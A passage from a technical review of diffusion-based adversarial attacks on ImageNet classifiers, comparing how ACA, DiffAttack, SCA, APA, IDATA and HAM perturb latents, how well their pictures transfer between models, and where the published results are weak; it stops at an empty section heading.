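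It is easier to defend the narrower claim that classifiers make mistakes on some natural-looking pictures that a diffusion model can produce, and that some of those mistakes may well involve snow or darkness. To show that a particular scene causes the mistakes, a tester would have to find the same error in real photographs, as Zhu and colleagues did when they searched for photographs of stretching cats. For I2A, a tester could compare its successful attacks with real snowy photographs of the same classes.

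### Robust classifiers since 2023

The Swin-L that I2A defeated no longer has the best score under pixel attacks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained AdvXL, a transformer with a billion parameters, on more than a billion web images. To save computing time, they used small pictures and weak attacks for most of the training, and full-size pictures and stronger attacks only at the end. AdvXL reached 83.9% accuracy on untouched photographs and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, where Swin-L reached 59.6%. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) includes AdvXL image encoders in its comparison of models that caption pictures and answer questions about them, with pixel limits of 4/255 and 8/255.

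Wang and colleagues report that AdvXL also resists types of attack that were not used in its training. These attacks still add noise, but limit its total size instead of the change to each pixel. Accuracy was 70.4% under one such limit and 46.7% under another. Wang and colleagues did not test edits like I2A's. Such a test would help show whether these edits fool models because the scenes are rare in training data, since AdvXL's billion web images should include far more objects in snow and darkness than ImageNet does. If so, AdvXL should resist the edits much better than Swin-L.

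The closest recent test of robust classifiers on large, visible changes used generated pictures instead of edited photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) searched BigGAN's inputs for pictures on which two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, including the same Swin-L, confidently disagreed. One classifier might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, and each of 1,008 pictures received ten judgements.

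Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures aimed at it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time, so most of the pictures were not ambiguous. The average across the four classifiers had to be 50%, because whenever two of them disagreed, exactly one matched the person. But a classifier that judged pictures as people do could still have scored above 85%, leaving the others below 50%.

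Reznik and colleagues also tested the pictures on 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make them. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that were more accurate under pixel attacks did not agree more closely with people. Reznik and colleagues think this is because adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only within a small distance of natural photographs, and does not directly guide where the boundaries between classes should lie further out. Swin-L's accuracies of 59.56% under AutoAttack and 4.98% under I2A are consistent with this, since AutoAttack stays within that distance and I2A does not.

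## Transfer tests that perturb a photograph's latent: ACA and DiffAttack

Instruct2Attack relies on the gradients of the classifier under attack. Two attacks from 2023, the Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) and DiffAttack, need only the gradients of a surrogate. Both alter the latent of an inverted photograph in Stable Diffusion. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues introduced ACA in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li et al., 2023), and a separate group led by Jianqi Chen introduced DiffAttack in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen et al., 2023).

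### Moving along the space of natural images

Most earlier unrestricted attacks change one property of a picture, within limits their designers set in advance. ColorFool, for example, restricts colour changes for a hand-picked list of subjects whose colours people are sensitive to, and recolours everything else more freely. Natural Color Fool (NCF) takes its new colours from a library built from one scene dataset. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues argue that such choices keep the pictures realistic but leave the attack few changes to choose from.

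Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues call their alternative content-based unrestricted attack. It treats natural images as a surface within the much larger space of all possible pixel arrays, most of which look like noise. A good generator provides coordinates for this surface. An attacker can find a photograph's coordinates and move them in the direction that increases a classifier's error. Colour, texture and shape can all change together, and the result should still look natural. The generator needs enough capacity to produce realistic pictures, and its coordinates must correspond to recognisable properties of an image. Chen and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion as a compromise between quality and the amount of computation required.

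The premise concerns only realism, and an image can stay realistic after its original label stops being correct. The surface contains natural pictures of every subject, so a path that starts at a photograph of a strawberry can stay on the surface and still reach a picture of something else. ACA therefore needs another way to keep the image close to the original photograph.

### ACA step by step

The attack first asks BLIP-2, the captioning model that Instruct2Attack also uses, for a detailed description of the photograph. The caption's text embedding is $c$. Next comes inversion, which applies the DDIM step in the noisy direction:

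$$
z_{t+1}=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t+1}}{\alpha_t}}\;z_t+\sqrt{\alpha_{t+1}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{\alpha_{t+1}}-1}-\sqrt{\frac{1}{\alpha_t}-1}\right)\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c).
$$

ACA runs 50 of these steps at guidance weight $w=1$ and stores every latent along the way, from $z^*_0$ (the photograph) to $z^*_T$ (the starting noise). To reconstruct the photograph at the usual weight of 7.5, ACA uses the null-text inversion of Mokady and colleagues. It starts from $\bar z_T=z^*_T$ and, at each denoising step, tunes the empty prompt's embedding $\varnothing_t$ to minimise

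$$
\big\lVert z^*_{t-1}-z_{t-1}(\bar z_t,t,c,\varnothing_t)\big\rVert_2^2 ,
$$

where $z_{t-1}(\cdot)$ is the latent that the guided step produces. After ten rounds of tuning, it continues from the latent it actually reached. The reconstructions are good enough for a classifier. Ten ImageNet models mislabelled 7.4% of them on average, compared with 6.8% of the original photographs.

The attack then keeps all the embeddings fixed and adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the starting noise. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues reason that the caption's embedding protects the picture's meaning and the tuned empty prompts protect the reconstruction, so neither should change. The search is

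$$
\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\;L=\underbrace{L_{\text{ce}}\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}),y\big)}_{\text{fool the surrogate}}-\;\beta\,\underbrace{d(x_{\text{adv}},x)}_{\text{stay near the photograph}},
$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $y$ its label, $f$ the surrogate, $L_{\text{ce}}$ the cross-entropy error, $x_{\text{adv}}$ the picture denoised from $\bar z_T+\delta$, and $\beta=0.1$. The paper defines $d$ as the mean squared difference between pixels. The code that Chen and colleagues released uses the total Euclidean length of the difference instead, which is a far heavier penalty on a picture with 150,528 colour values.

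Each of the ten rounds generates the complete picture, computes a gradient and updates the perturbation:

$$
g_k=\mu\,g_{k-1}+\frac{\nabla_{z_T}L}{\lVert\nabla_{z_T}L\rVert_1},\qquad
\delta_k=\Pi_\kappa\big(\delta_{k-1}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(g_k)\big).
$$

The momentum $g$ adds up the gradients from all rounds, with equal weight because $\mu=1$. Each round moves every entry of the noise up or down by $\eta=0.04$, and $\Pi_\kappa$ limits the total change to each entry to $\kappa=0.1$. An entry that keeps moving in the same direction reaches this limit in the third round. The starting noise has a standard deviation of about 1, so the limit is about a tenth of that. The code returns the latest version that fooled the surrogate, or the last version if none did.

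### The skip gradient and the constant that cancels

The update requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the starting noise. By the chain rule this is

$$
\nabla_{z_T}L=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0}\cdot\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_1}\cdot\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial z_2}\cdots\frac{\partial z_{T-1}}{\partial z_T}.
$$

Every factor after the first requires a pass back through the denoising network. SD-NAE computes such a chain, but only for 20 steps and much smaller pictures. ACA's 50 steps at 512 by 512 pixels would need far more than a graphics card holds, so it replaces everything after the first factor with a constant. The argument starts from the formula for a noised latent, $z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. Solving for $z_0$ and treating the noise $\epsilon$ as fixed gives

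$$
\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_t}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},
$$

which is about 14.58 at the last step of Stable Diffusion's schedule. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues call this constant $\rho$ and the shortcut the skip gradient, $\nabla_{z_T}L\approx\rho\,\partial L/\partial z_0$.

The value of $\rho$ has no effect on the attack. The update divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, and for any positive $\rho$

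$$
\frac{\rho\,\partial L/\partial z_0}{\lVert\rho\,\partial L/\partial z_0\rVert_1}=\frac{\partial L/\partial z_0}{\lVert\partial L/\partial z_0\rVert_1}.
$$

The constant 14.58 does not appear in the attack script. Including it would not change the picture, because the sign function discards any positive scale common to the whole gradient. The script computes the gradient at the finished latent and uses its direction to update the starting noise.

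What matters is whether that direction is right. During denoising, $\epsilon$ is not fixed. It is the network's estimate $\tilde\epsilon$, which changes when the latent changes. The true derivative of one DDIM step is

$$
\frac{\partial z_{t-1}}{\partial z_t}=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}\;I+\left(\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}-\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)}{\alpha_t}}\right)\frac{\partial\tilde\epsilon}{\partial z_t},
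$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying only the first terms of all the steps gives almost exactly $1/\sqrt{\alpha_T}$. The skip gradient thus amounts to ignoring the network's response at every step.

That response can't be small. If the finished latent moved 14.58 times as far as the noise, a perturbation of 0.1 would shift its entries by about 1.5. Stable Diffusion scales finished latents to a standard deviation of roughly 1, so a shift that large would wreck the picture. ACA's published examples are recognisable photographs, so the network must cancel most of the perturbation. If $J$ is the true derivative of the finished latent with respect to the noise, and $u$ is the gradient of the loss at the finished latent, then to first order a step of $\kappa\operatorname{sign}(u)$ in the noise changes the loss by $\kappa\,u^{\top}J\operatorname{sign}(u)$. ACA works as long as this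 number is usually positive, which is a much weaker requirement than $J=\rho I$. This is plausible because a latent keeps the same grid from first step to last, and changing one corner of the noise mostly affects that corner of the picture. *AdvDiff* makes a similar assumption when it adds a gradient from the finished picture to the starting noise.

The results give some indirect evidence that the surrogate's gradient matters. Pictures that ACA made against a ResNet-50 fooled it 88.3% of the time, while pictures made against three other surrogates fooled it between 60.2% and 62.6% of the time. The ResNet-50's own gradient must account for some of this difference, although part of it arises because the attack keeps a version that fooled the surrogate. The roughly 60% success rate with the other surrogates is harder to attribute. A random perturbation of the same size would also change the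 picture, but the published comparisons include only an unperturbed reconstruction as a control, so it is unclear how much of the transfer depends on any gradient.

### How well ACA transfers

The tests used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's classes and ten ordinary classifiers: six convolutional networks and four transformers or hybrids of the two. Four of the ten served as surrogates. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues also made pictures against ViT-B and tested them on eleven defences, including six that clean up the input and three adversarially trained Inception networks. The table gives the average share of pictures that the other classifiers mislabelled.

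| Targets and surrogate | ACA | Strongest earlier attack | Weakest earlier attack (ADef) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MobileNet-v2 | 54.4% | 40.3% (NCF) | 8.0% |
| Ordinary, ResNet-50 | 59.5% | 41.9% (NCF) | 9.1% |
| Ordinary, MobileViT-S | 56.9% | 40.9% (NCF) | 8.3% |
| Ordinary, ViT-B | 58.7% | 36.2% (SAE) | 9.4% |
| Defended, ViT-B | 58.1% | 31.2% (NCF) | 10.3% |

SAE changes colours, and ADef bends the image slightly. ACA's average gain over earlier attacks is 13.3 to 50.4 percentage points on ordinary models and 16.8 to 48.0 on defended ones according to the abstract, but 14.1 to 50.4 and 26.9 to 47.8 according to the tables. The upper figures come from the comparison with ADef, which barely transfers, so the lower figures better indicate the improvement.

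The success rate is the percentage of images misclassified, and it includes photographs that the classifier already got wrong, because the code doesn't filter them out first. Untouched photographs would therefore score 6.8%. Excluding these photographs changes ACA's result only slightly. If every photograph misclassified beforehand stayed misclassified, the images made against ResNet-50 turned about 56.5% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with the reported 59.5%. The same correction lowers ADef's rate from 9.1% to about 2.4%.

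ACA's lead comes mostly from targets unlike the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, NCF fooled MobileNet-v2 slightly more often than ACA (71.2% against 69.3%), but ACA fooled Swin-B, a transformer, 51.9% of the time, against 19.8% for NCF. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues say ACA performs evenly because the space of natural images determines transfer, whatever the model's architecture. They add that the diffusion model, like transformers, contains attention layers.

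The same numbers could also mean that some of ACA's pictures no longer show the labelled object. Every good classifier would then stop giving those pictures the old label, and the rates on different models would converge. Swin-B misclassifies 3.5% of untouched photographs and MobileNet-v2 misclassifies 12.1%, so one would expect Swin-B to cope better with pictures that are merely unusual. It does so by a wide margin under NCF, but by much less under ACA. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ACA sometimes alters the main subject, and suspect that the cause is captions that describe the photograph badly.

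Neither the penalty on pixel distance nor the image-quality scores rule this out. The scores come from networks that rate a single picture without seeing the original. NIMA, for example, was trained on people's ratings of how attractive photographs are, so its score would not fall if a strawberry turned into an equally attractive tomato. ACA's pictures scored higher than the untouched photographs on all five measures, including 5.54 against 5.15 on NIMA. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues note that the training pictures for such scores include retouched ones.

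The results also look similar across defences. An adversarially trained Inception network mislabelled 59.8% of ACA's pictures, and putting DiffPure in front of it raised the rate to 63.7%. DiffPure also raised the error on untouched photographs, from 6.8% to 15.4%. ACA probably survives purification because its pictures have already passed through a diffusion model. The adversarially trained networks were trained to resist small pixel changes with a method published in 2018, so these results are weak evidence of how ACA would perform against stronger defended classifiers, such as the Swin-L in the Instruct2Attack tests.

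ACA takes about 125 seconds per picture on an A100 GPU, half for the inversion and half for the attack. SAE takes 9 seconds. Later attacks are designed to preserve more of the photograph and run faster.

### DiffAttack: fewer steps and two attention penalties

DiffAttack goes only part of the way back to noise. Of 20 sampling steps, it inverts the last five, ignoring the prompt as it does so. The latent at that point still holds the layout of the photograph. Like ACA, DiffAttack tunes the empty prompt to improve the reconstruction. It then optimises the latent directly, with no fixed limit on the change, by minimising

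$$
\underbrace{-10\,L_{\text{ce}}\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}),y\big)}_{\text{fool the surrogate}}\;+\;\underbrace{10{,}000\,\operatorname{Var}(A)}_{\text{spread the attention}}\;+\;\underbrace{100\,\lVert S-S^{\text{fix}}\rVert_2^2}_{\text{keep the structure}} .
$$

The map $A$ comes from the cross-attention layers. The prompt is the name of the photograph's class, and $A$ records how strongly each region responds to it, averaged over the denoising steps. For a photograph of a hot air balloon, the map is bright on the balloon and dark elsewhere. Lowering the map's variance evens it out, so that the diffusion model no longer connects the word with the object. Jianqi Chen and colleagues treat the diffusion model as a second surrogate. It has learned to recognise objects from a huge collection of captioned pictures, so a change that stops it recognising an object may also work on other models.

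The map $S$ comes from the self-attention layers, which compare each region with the other regions of the same picture. It reflects structure more than appearance. DiffAttack denoises an unaltered copy of the latent alongside the altered one and penalises any difference between their self-attention maps. The attack can then change a balloon's pattern more easily than its outline.

The first of the two attention terms, the cross-attention term, contributes little. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ten other classifiers labelled 66.5% of the pictures correctly without it and 65.4% with it. Moving the attack from pixels to latents made a larger difference. A pixel attack limited to changes of 16 out of 255 colour levels left accuracy at 74.5% on ordinary models and 68.0% on four adversarially trained ones. Changing the latent instead, without the cross-attention term, left accuracy at 66.5%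 and 46.9% respectively.

Jianqi Chen and colleagues also tried confining the changes to the object. The pictures looked closer to the originals, but accuracy on the other models rose from 65.4% to between 73.3% and 76.5%. They infer that classifiers use the background too, though confining the changes also reduces their total amount.

### DiffAttack's transfer results

DiffAttack's main tests used the same 1,000 photographs as ACA's, reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, and eleven classifiers, which were a mix of convolutional networks, transformers and MLPs. The results are given as accuracy after the attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The next table compares DiffAttack with the pixel attack that transferred best from each surrogate. The pixel attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, enough to add visible noise.

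| Surrogate | Accuracy after DiffAttack | Accuracy after best pixel attack | FID, DiffAttack | FID, pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.2% | 40.9% | 62.6 | 79.8 |
| VGG-19 | 38.2% | 49.0% | 63.9 | 82.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 40.5% | 49.9% | 62.9 | 76.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 62.3 | 92.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 22.2% | 20.5% | 73.3 | 99.4 |
| Swin-B | 38.8% | 40.6% | 65.5 | 89.7 |
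| ViT-B | 32.2% | 32.4% | 66.4 | 70.2 |
| DeiT-B | 31.2% | 25.7% | 67.6 | 75.8 |
| Mixer-B | 46.8% | 47.3% | 64.2 | 85.5 |

Average accuracy on the untouched photographs was 89.4%, and their FID was 57.8. DiffAttack transferred best from six of the nine surrogates, but its lead was clear only with VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2. Its advantage in image quality is more consistent. The LPIPS distance from the original photograph averaged between 0.13 and 0.15, about half of what Instruct2Attack allows.

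Attacks that transfer better also damage the picture more. A combination of three pixel attacks on VGG-19 cut accuracy on the other models to 26.2%, compared with 38.2% for DiffAttack, but the combination's FID was 104.5. When Jianqi Chen and colleagues removed DiffAttack's structural controls, accuracy fell to 25.5%, with an FID of 96.2. They had added those controls because pictures can lose most of the photograph's content without them.

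The purification test used Inception-v3, which was also the surrogate. DiffPure raised accuracy on DiffAttack's pictures from 13.9% to 27.8%, a gain of 13.9 points and the smallest among the eight attacks compared. However, accuracy after purification was lower on pictures from PI-FGSM, a pixel attack, where it rose from 0% to 21.5%.

DiffAttack takes 30 seconds and 14 GB of memory per picture on an RTX 3090. Most of the pixel attacks take less than a second.

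### Reading a transfer rate

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attacks can be roughly compared on the four other classifiers that both studies tested. The table shows error rates before and after each attack.

| Target | ACA | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v2 | 12.1% → 69.3% | 13.1% → 77.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 4.8% → 61.6% | 19.5% → 69.0% |
| ViT-B | 8.9% → 52.9% | 6.3% → 51.2% |
| Swin-B | 3.5% → 51.9% | 4.1% → 56.2% |

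ACA and DiffAttack transfer about equally well. On Inception-v3, DiffAttack is no stronger than ACA after subtracting the errors the model made before the attack, although its raw error rate is higher. Those earlier errors are four times as frequent in the DiffAttack study as in the ACA study, even though the photographs should be the same. The smaller picture size may be the reason.

The choice of surrogate matters even more. ViT-B labelled 75.2% of DiffAttack's pictures correctly when Inception-v3 was the surrogate and 26.7% when ConvNeXt was. A low transfer rate may therefore mean that the surrogate was poor rather than that the target classifier is robust. Attacking several surrogates at once reduces the risk of confusing the two. The remaining classifiers' accuracy was 27.6% on pictures made against VGG-19 and Swin-B together, compared with 37.8% on pictures made against VGG-19 alone.

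A high transfer rate is better evidence because it shows that someone without the target's weights can produce pictures that it misclassifies, and it makes the error unlikely to be a quirk of one network. But transfer can't distinguish a weakness that many models share from an edit that changed the picture's subject, which the models then correctly classify. Neither group required a person to confirm the label before counting a success.

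An attacker who relies on transfer has little control over which wrong label the target model gives. Jianqi Chen and colleagues tried to force a particular wrong label, using VGG-19 as the surrogate. DiffAttack succeeded 61.4% of the time against VGG-19 itself but only 0.1% of the time against the other models, where the pixel attacks succeeded at most 0.6% of the time. Making the step ten times larger raised DiffAttack's rates to 99.8% and 3.7%, but doubled FID to 147.2.

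### Why changing the latent failed in SD-NAE

ACA and DiffAttack fool their surrogate models most of the time by changing a photograph's latent. When Lin and colleagues changed a latent in their SD-NAE experiments, the attack succeeded in only 10% of runs. All three studies attacked a ResNet-50, but they differ in nearly everything else.

| | SD-NAE's latent test | ACA | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
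| Starting point | Random noise that gives a correctly classified picture | Photograph inverted through all 50 steps | Photograph inverted through 5 of 20 steps |
| Gradient | Through all 20 denoising steps | Taken at the finished latent and applied to the noise | Through 5 denoising steps |
| Largest change to an entry | About 0.02 | 0.1 | About 0.3 |
| Who judged the label | The researchers | Nobody | Nobody |
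| Success against ResNet-50 | 10% | 88.3% | 96.3% |

The 0.02 figure assumes the same optimiser settings for the latent as for the word. If that assumption is right, ACA's results make step size the most likely explanation, because ACA's first round alone moves every entry twice as far as SD-NAE's whole search could. DiffAttack's attempt to force a chosen label also supports this explanation, since a larger step raised the success rate from 61.4% to 99.8%.

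The fading gradient that Lin and colleagues suspect would hardly matter by itself. Their optimiser, Adam, divides each entry's gradient by its recent size, so a gradient a thousand times weaker moves the latent almost as far. The factor of 14.58 drops out of ACA for the same reason. The search would stop only if the gradient became inaccurate, and a moderately inaccurate gradient would probably still have been good enough, since ACA succeeds with a crude approximation.

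The starting images also favour ACA and DiffAttack. SD-NAE started only from correctly classified images of easy classes, while the photographs used in the other two studies included some that the classifier already got wrong. DiffAttack's latent is closer to a compressed photograph than to starting noise, so of the two attacks, only ACA directly contradicts the SD-NAE result.

Human judgement accounts for an unknown part of the gap, since only Lin and colleagues rejected pictures whose subject had changed. A judge would have to reject almost nine in ten of ACA's successes to bring its 88.3% down to 10%, which seems too many for human judgement to explain the whole gap.

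Jianqi Chen and colleagues compared changing the text with changing the latent in their own attack, using photographs and Inception-v3 as the surrogate. To change the text, they replaced the class name with that of the classifier's second-ranked class and optimised its embedding. This left the surrogate with 13.4% accuracy, against 13.9% for changing the latent, so neither had an advantage in the white-box test. On the other models, accuracy was 80.1% with the text version and 65.4% with the latent version. They think changing the text affects the picture's overall meaning but gives little control over local areas. The text version also stayed closer to real photographs, with an FID of 58.8 against 62.3, and may have transferred less partly because it changed the images less.

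No published experiment isolates the effect of step size. A direct test would repeat SD-NAE's latent search from the same 200 starting points with ACA's step size of 0.04 and limit of 0.1, and have the same judges check the results.

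## Black-box tests aimed at preserving content and cutting cost

ACA and DiffAttack transfer well, but their pictures can lose part of the scene. *SCA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a woman sitting in a sled with a man standing beside her. In the adversarial version, the woman has disappeared. In a second example, the main object is deformed. ACA is also slow, taking about two minutes per photograph. Later black-box attacks are designed to keep more of the photograph, run faster, or both. Their main tests use the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs as ACA and DiffAttack.

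### Storing the noise of every step

DDIM inversion only approximates the path back to the starting noise, and ACA needs null-text tuning to repair the errors. SCA (Semantic-Consistent Unrestricted Adversarial Attack) uses an inversion that is exact by construction. It first makes a noised copy $z_t$ of the photograph's latent for every step, drawing fresh noise each time. It then works out what the sampler would have to add to get from each copy to the next cleaner one:

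$$
n_t=\frac{z_{t-1}-m_t}{\sigma_t}.
$$

Here $m_t$ is the sampler's prediction for the next latent and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise it normally adds. SCA stores the noise maps $n_t$. Denoising with these maps instead of random noise reproduces the photograph, because $n_t$ makes up for whatever the prediction missed. The copies have independent noise, so neighbouring ones lie far apart and the maps connecting them must be large. The maps therefore contain much of the photograph's information, and they stay fixed while the attack changes the starting noise $z_T$.

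A multimodal language model, LLaVA-NeXT, writes a detailed caption to guide the denoising. Zihao Pan and colleagues compare captions on a photograph of a coffee cup. With a one-line caption from BLIP-2, the model that ACA uses, the scene strayed from the original. With no caption, the picture hardly changed and the attack failed. A faster sampler, DPM-Solver++, combines the estimates from two neighbouring steps and needs only 10 to 20 steps in total.

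SCA also replaces ACA's skip gradient, which ignores how the denoising network responds to a change in the noise. It tries $N$ small random changes $u_n$ to the starting noise and observes how each one alters the finished picture:

$$
\nabla_{z_T}L\;\approx\;\frac{1}{Ns}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\cdot\big[G(z_T+s\,u_n)-G(z_T)\big]\Big)\,u_n .
$$

Here $G$ is the whole denoising process, $s$ is a small step, and $\partial L/\partial x$ is the surrogate's ordinary gradient on the finished picture $x$. A random change gets a large weight if it alters the picture in a way that raises the surrogate's error. With ViT-B as the surrogate, this estimate fooled four other classifiers 56.7% of the time on average, compared with 23.5% for the skip gradient. A version that ignored the sampling process reached 6.9%, barely above the 5.8% error rate on untouched photographs. Transfer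 in SCA therefore depends on a good gradient and not just on disturbing the noise. The published tests of ACA don't show whether the same is true of ACA.

The main experiment used ACA's four surrogates and ten targets. SCA's average success rates look three to four points better than ACA's, but the averages for SCA include the surrogate itself and those for ACA do not. Without the surrogate, the two attacks tie:

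| Surrogate | SCA | ACA |
|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-S | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 54.5% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 59.3% | 59.5% |
| ViT-B | 58.7% | 58.7% |

SCA's pictures are much closer to the originals, with an average LPIPS of 0.136 against 0.597 for ACA. If both results hold, most of the change ACA makes to a photograph doesn't help the attack transfer. However, the success rates are surprisingly similar for two attacks that produce such different pictures. With ViT-B as the surrogate, the rates on seven of the nine target models differ by half a point or less. None of the later studies described below reran SCA, so an independent test would be useful.

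On an A100 graphics card with MobileNet-v2 as the surrogate, SCA took 9.85 seconds per picture and ACA took 125.33. SCA was faster than expected from its description. ACA's attack phase takes about an eighth of a second per denoising step, and at that rate SCA's ten rounds of ten steps would take 12 seconds, not counting the random trials. Perhaps many searches stop early, since SCA ends once the attack succeeds.

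### Fitting the generator to one photograph

*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* treats the attacker as having two preferences, one for a picture that looks like the original and one for a picture that fools classifiers. These conflict because the easiest way to fool a classifier is to damage the picture. When a single search pursued both, putting more weight on similarity lowered the success rate, so the paper's method, APA, handles them in two stages.

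The first stage fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on the one photograph under attack. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, known as LoRA weights, $\Delta\theta$. The reward is the ordinary training objective of a diffusion model with its sign reversed:

$$
R(\Delta\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(z_t,t,c)\big\rVert^2 .
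$$

The fine-tuned network learns to restore this photograph from any amount of noise, so disturbing the latent damages the image less. The tester has to repeat the fine-tuning for every photograph but never trains on the whole dataset.

The second stage inverts the photograph to starting noise, then changes that noise over ten rounds using a surrogate's gradient. Each entry of the noise can change by at most 0.4, four times ACA's limit. During the last ten denoising steps, APA also steers towards a wrong answer, as *AdvDiff* does, but it gives the surrogate a blend of the predicted clean image and the original photograph. To avoid changes that work only on the surrogate, APA averages the gradient over pictures predicted at different steps, with random resizing, padding and brightness. One version of APA uses the skip gradient. The other computes the true gradient through ten steps and saves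 memory by recalculating intermediate results as needed.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and nine other classifiers as targets, the additions had these effects:

| Version of APA | Average success on other classifiers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and latent search only | 48.3% |
| With steering | 54.9% |
| With gradient averaging | 62.4% |
| With both | 75.3% |
| With both and the true gradient | 88.0% |

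The first row is below ACA's 59.5%, even though the limit on the latent is four times as large. Fitting the generator to the photograph evidently makes the picture harder to change, which reduces transfer. The second stage then raises transfer by far more than was lost. The full version's LPIPS is 0.23, against 0.37 for ACA.

Jiang and colleagues also tested APA against twelve defences, using ViT-B as the surrogate. APA's average success rate was 70.2%, compared with 57.5% for ACA. ACA did better only against the newest adversarially trained classifier, a ViT-B from 2023, which it fooled 51.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for APA.

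The fine-tuning makes APA slow. In later timings on an L40 GPU, APA with the true gradient took 83 seconds per image, compared with 115 for ACA and 18 for DiffAttack.

### Deeper gradients in less memory

The last row of that table suggests that accurate gradients are worth having, but an ordinary gradient calculation has to store the intermediate results of every denoising step. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, a different group from SCA's, avoid this by making each step reversible. They keep two copies of the latent, $p$ and $q$, and update them in turn:

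$$
p'=a\,p+b\,\epsilon_\theta(q),\qquad q'=a\,q+b\,\epsilon_\theta(p').
$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the DDIM formula. Because the second update uses the new $p'$, one can undo both exactly:

$$
q=\frac{q'-b\,\epsilon_\theta(p')}{a},\qquad p=\frac{p'-b\,\epsilon_\theta(q)}{a}.
$$

Each step then blends the copies slightly, which is also reversible. IDATA can therefore discard the intermediate latents and rebuild them one at a time during backpropagation. The idea comes from an earlier method for exact inversion. It reduced IDATA's peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 GB for an attack that starts 20 of 50 steps from the clean image.

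The attack uses a wavelet transform to split the latent into a half-size version, which holds the broad layout, and the remaining fine detail. It then searches for 20 rounds, perturbing only the half-size version and penalising LPIPS directly.

Yi Pan and colleagues tested IDATA with Stable Diffusion 2.0 on four surrogates and eleven classifiers. Attacks built on ResNet-50 had an average success rate of 62.7% on the other classifiers, compared with 65.0% for Swin-B and 56.6% for Mixer-B. The reported 43.0% for Inception-v3 includes the surrogate itself, and excluding it gives 37.6%. With the surrogate excluded from each average, IDATA leads ACA by only 0.8 to 2.2 points, but its LPIPS is about 0.13, compared with 0.38 for ACA. The comparison omits APA and reports memory use but not time per image, although rebuilding the latents takes additional computation.

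### Correcting the latent at every step

ACA, DiffAttack and IDATA each perturb the latent at one point and then denoise it without further changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* that small errors then accumulate and move the picture away from the space of natural images. Their attack, HAM, inverts the photograph through 12 of 30 steps, then perturbs the latent at each of the 12 denoising steps. Before each perturbation, it runs the remaining steps to preview the finished picture, a more thorough version of InSUR's look-ahead. It removes the part of the gradient along the predicted noise, because denoising would mostly cancel it, and makes smaller perturbations as the picture becomes cleaner.

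After each change, HAM realigns the perturbed latent $\hat z_t$ with $z^*_t$, the latent of the untouched photograph at the same step:

$$
\hat z_t\leftarrow\mu(z^*_t)+\sigma(z^*_t)\,\frac{\hat z_t-\mu(\hat z_t)}{\sigma(\hat z_t)} .
$$

This gives each channel of the latent its original mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The formula fixes only these two numbers per channel, or eight for a Stable Diffusion latent, although Zhijie Wang and colleagues describe it as returning the latent to the space of natural images. Shuffling all the positions in the latent would leave those eight numbers unchanged but destroy the picture. The correction can keep the latent's rough equivalent of overall brightness and contrast from drifting, but it can't ensure that the image keeps its content, such as the sled's passenger.

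HAM also drops the text prompt. Instead of the layers that match image regions with words, it runs a second pass of the layers that compare regions with one another. In an ablation with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this change lowered FID from 69.7 to 62.9 but did not improve transfer.

Four surrogates and ten classifiers gave these average success rates on the classifiers other than the surrogate:

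| Surrogate | HAM | ACA | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.6% | 63.9% | 60.4% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 67.6% | 61.6% | 59.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 56.1% | 62.3% | 34.5% |
| Swin-B | 63.4% | 63.2% | 59.7% |

HAM's LPIPS was about 0.20, compared with 0.24 for DiffAttack and more than 0.7 for ACA. HAM took 21.6 seconds per picture on an RTX 3090, while DiffAttack took 29.9 and ACA took over 200. The improvements of 10% to 20% in the abstract are relative to DiffAttack's rates. In percentage points, HAM's lead over DiffAttack ranges from 3.7 with Swin-B to 21.7 with Inception-v3, though ACA did better than both with Inception-v3.

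### Querying the target instead of a surrogate

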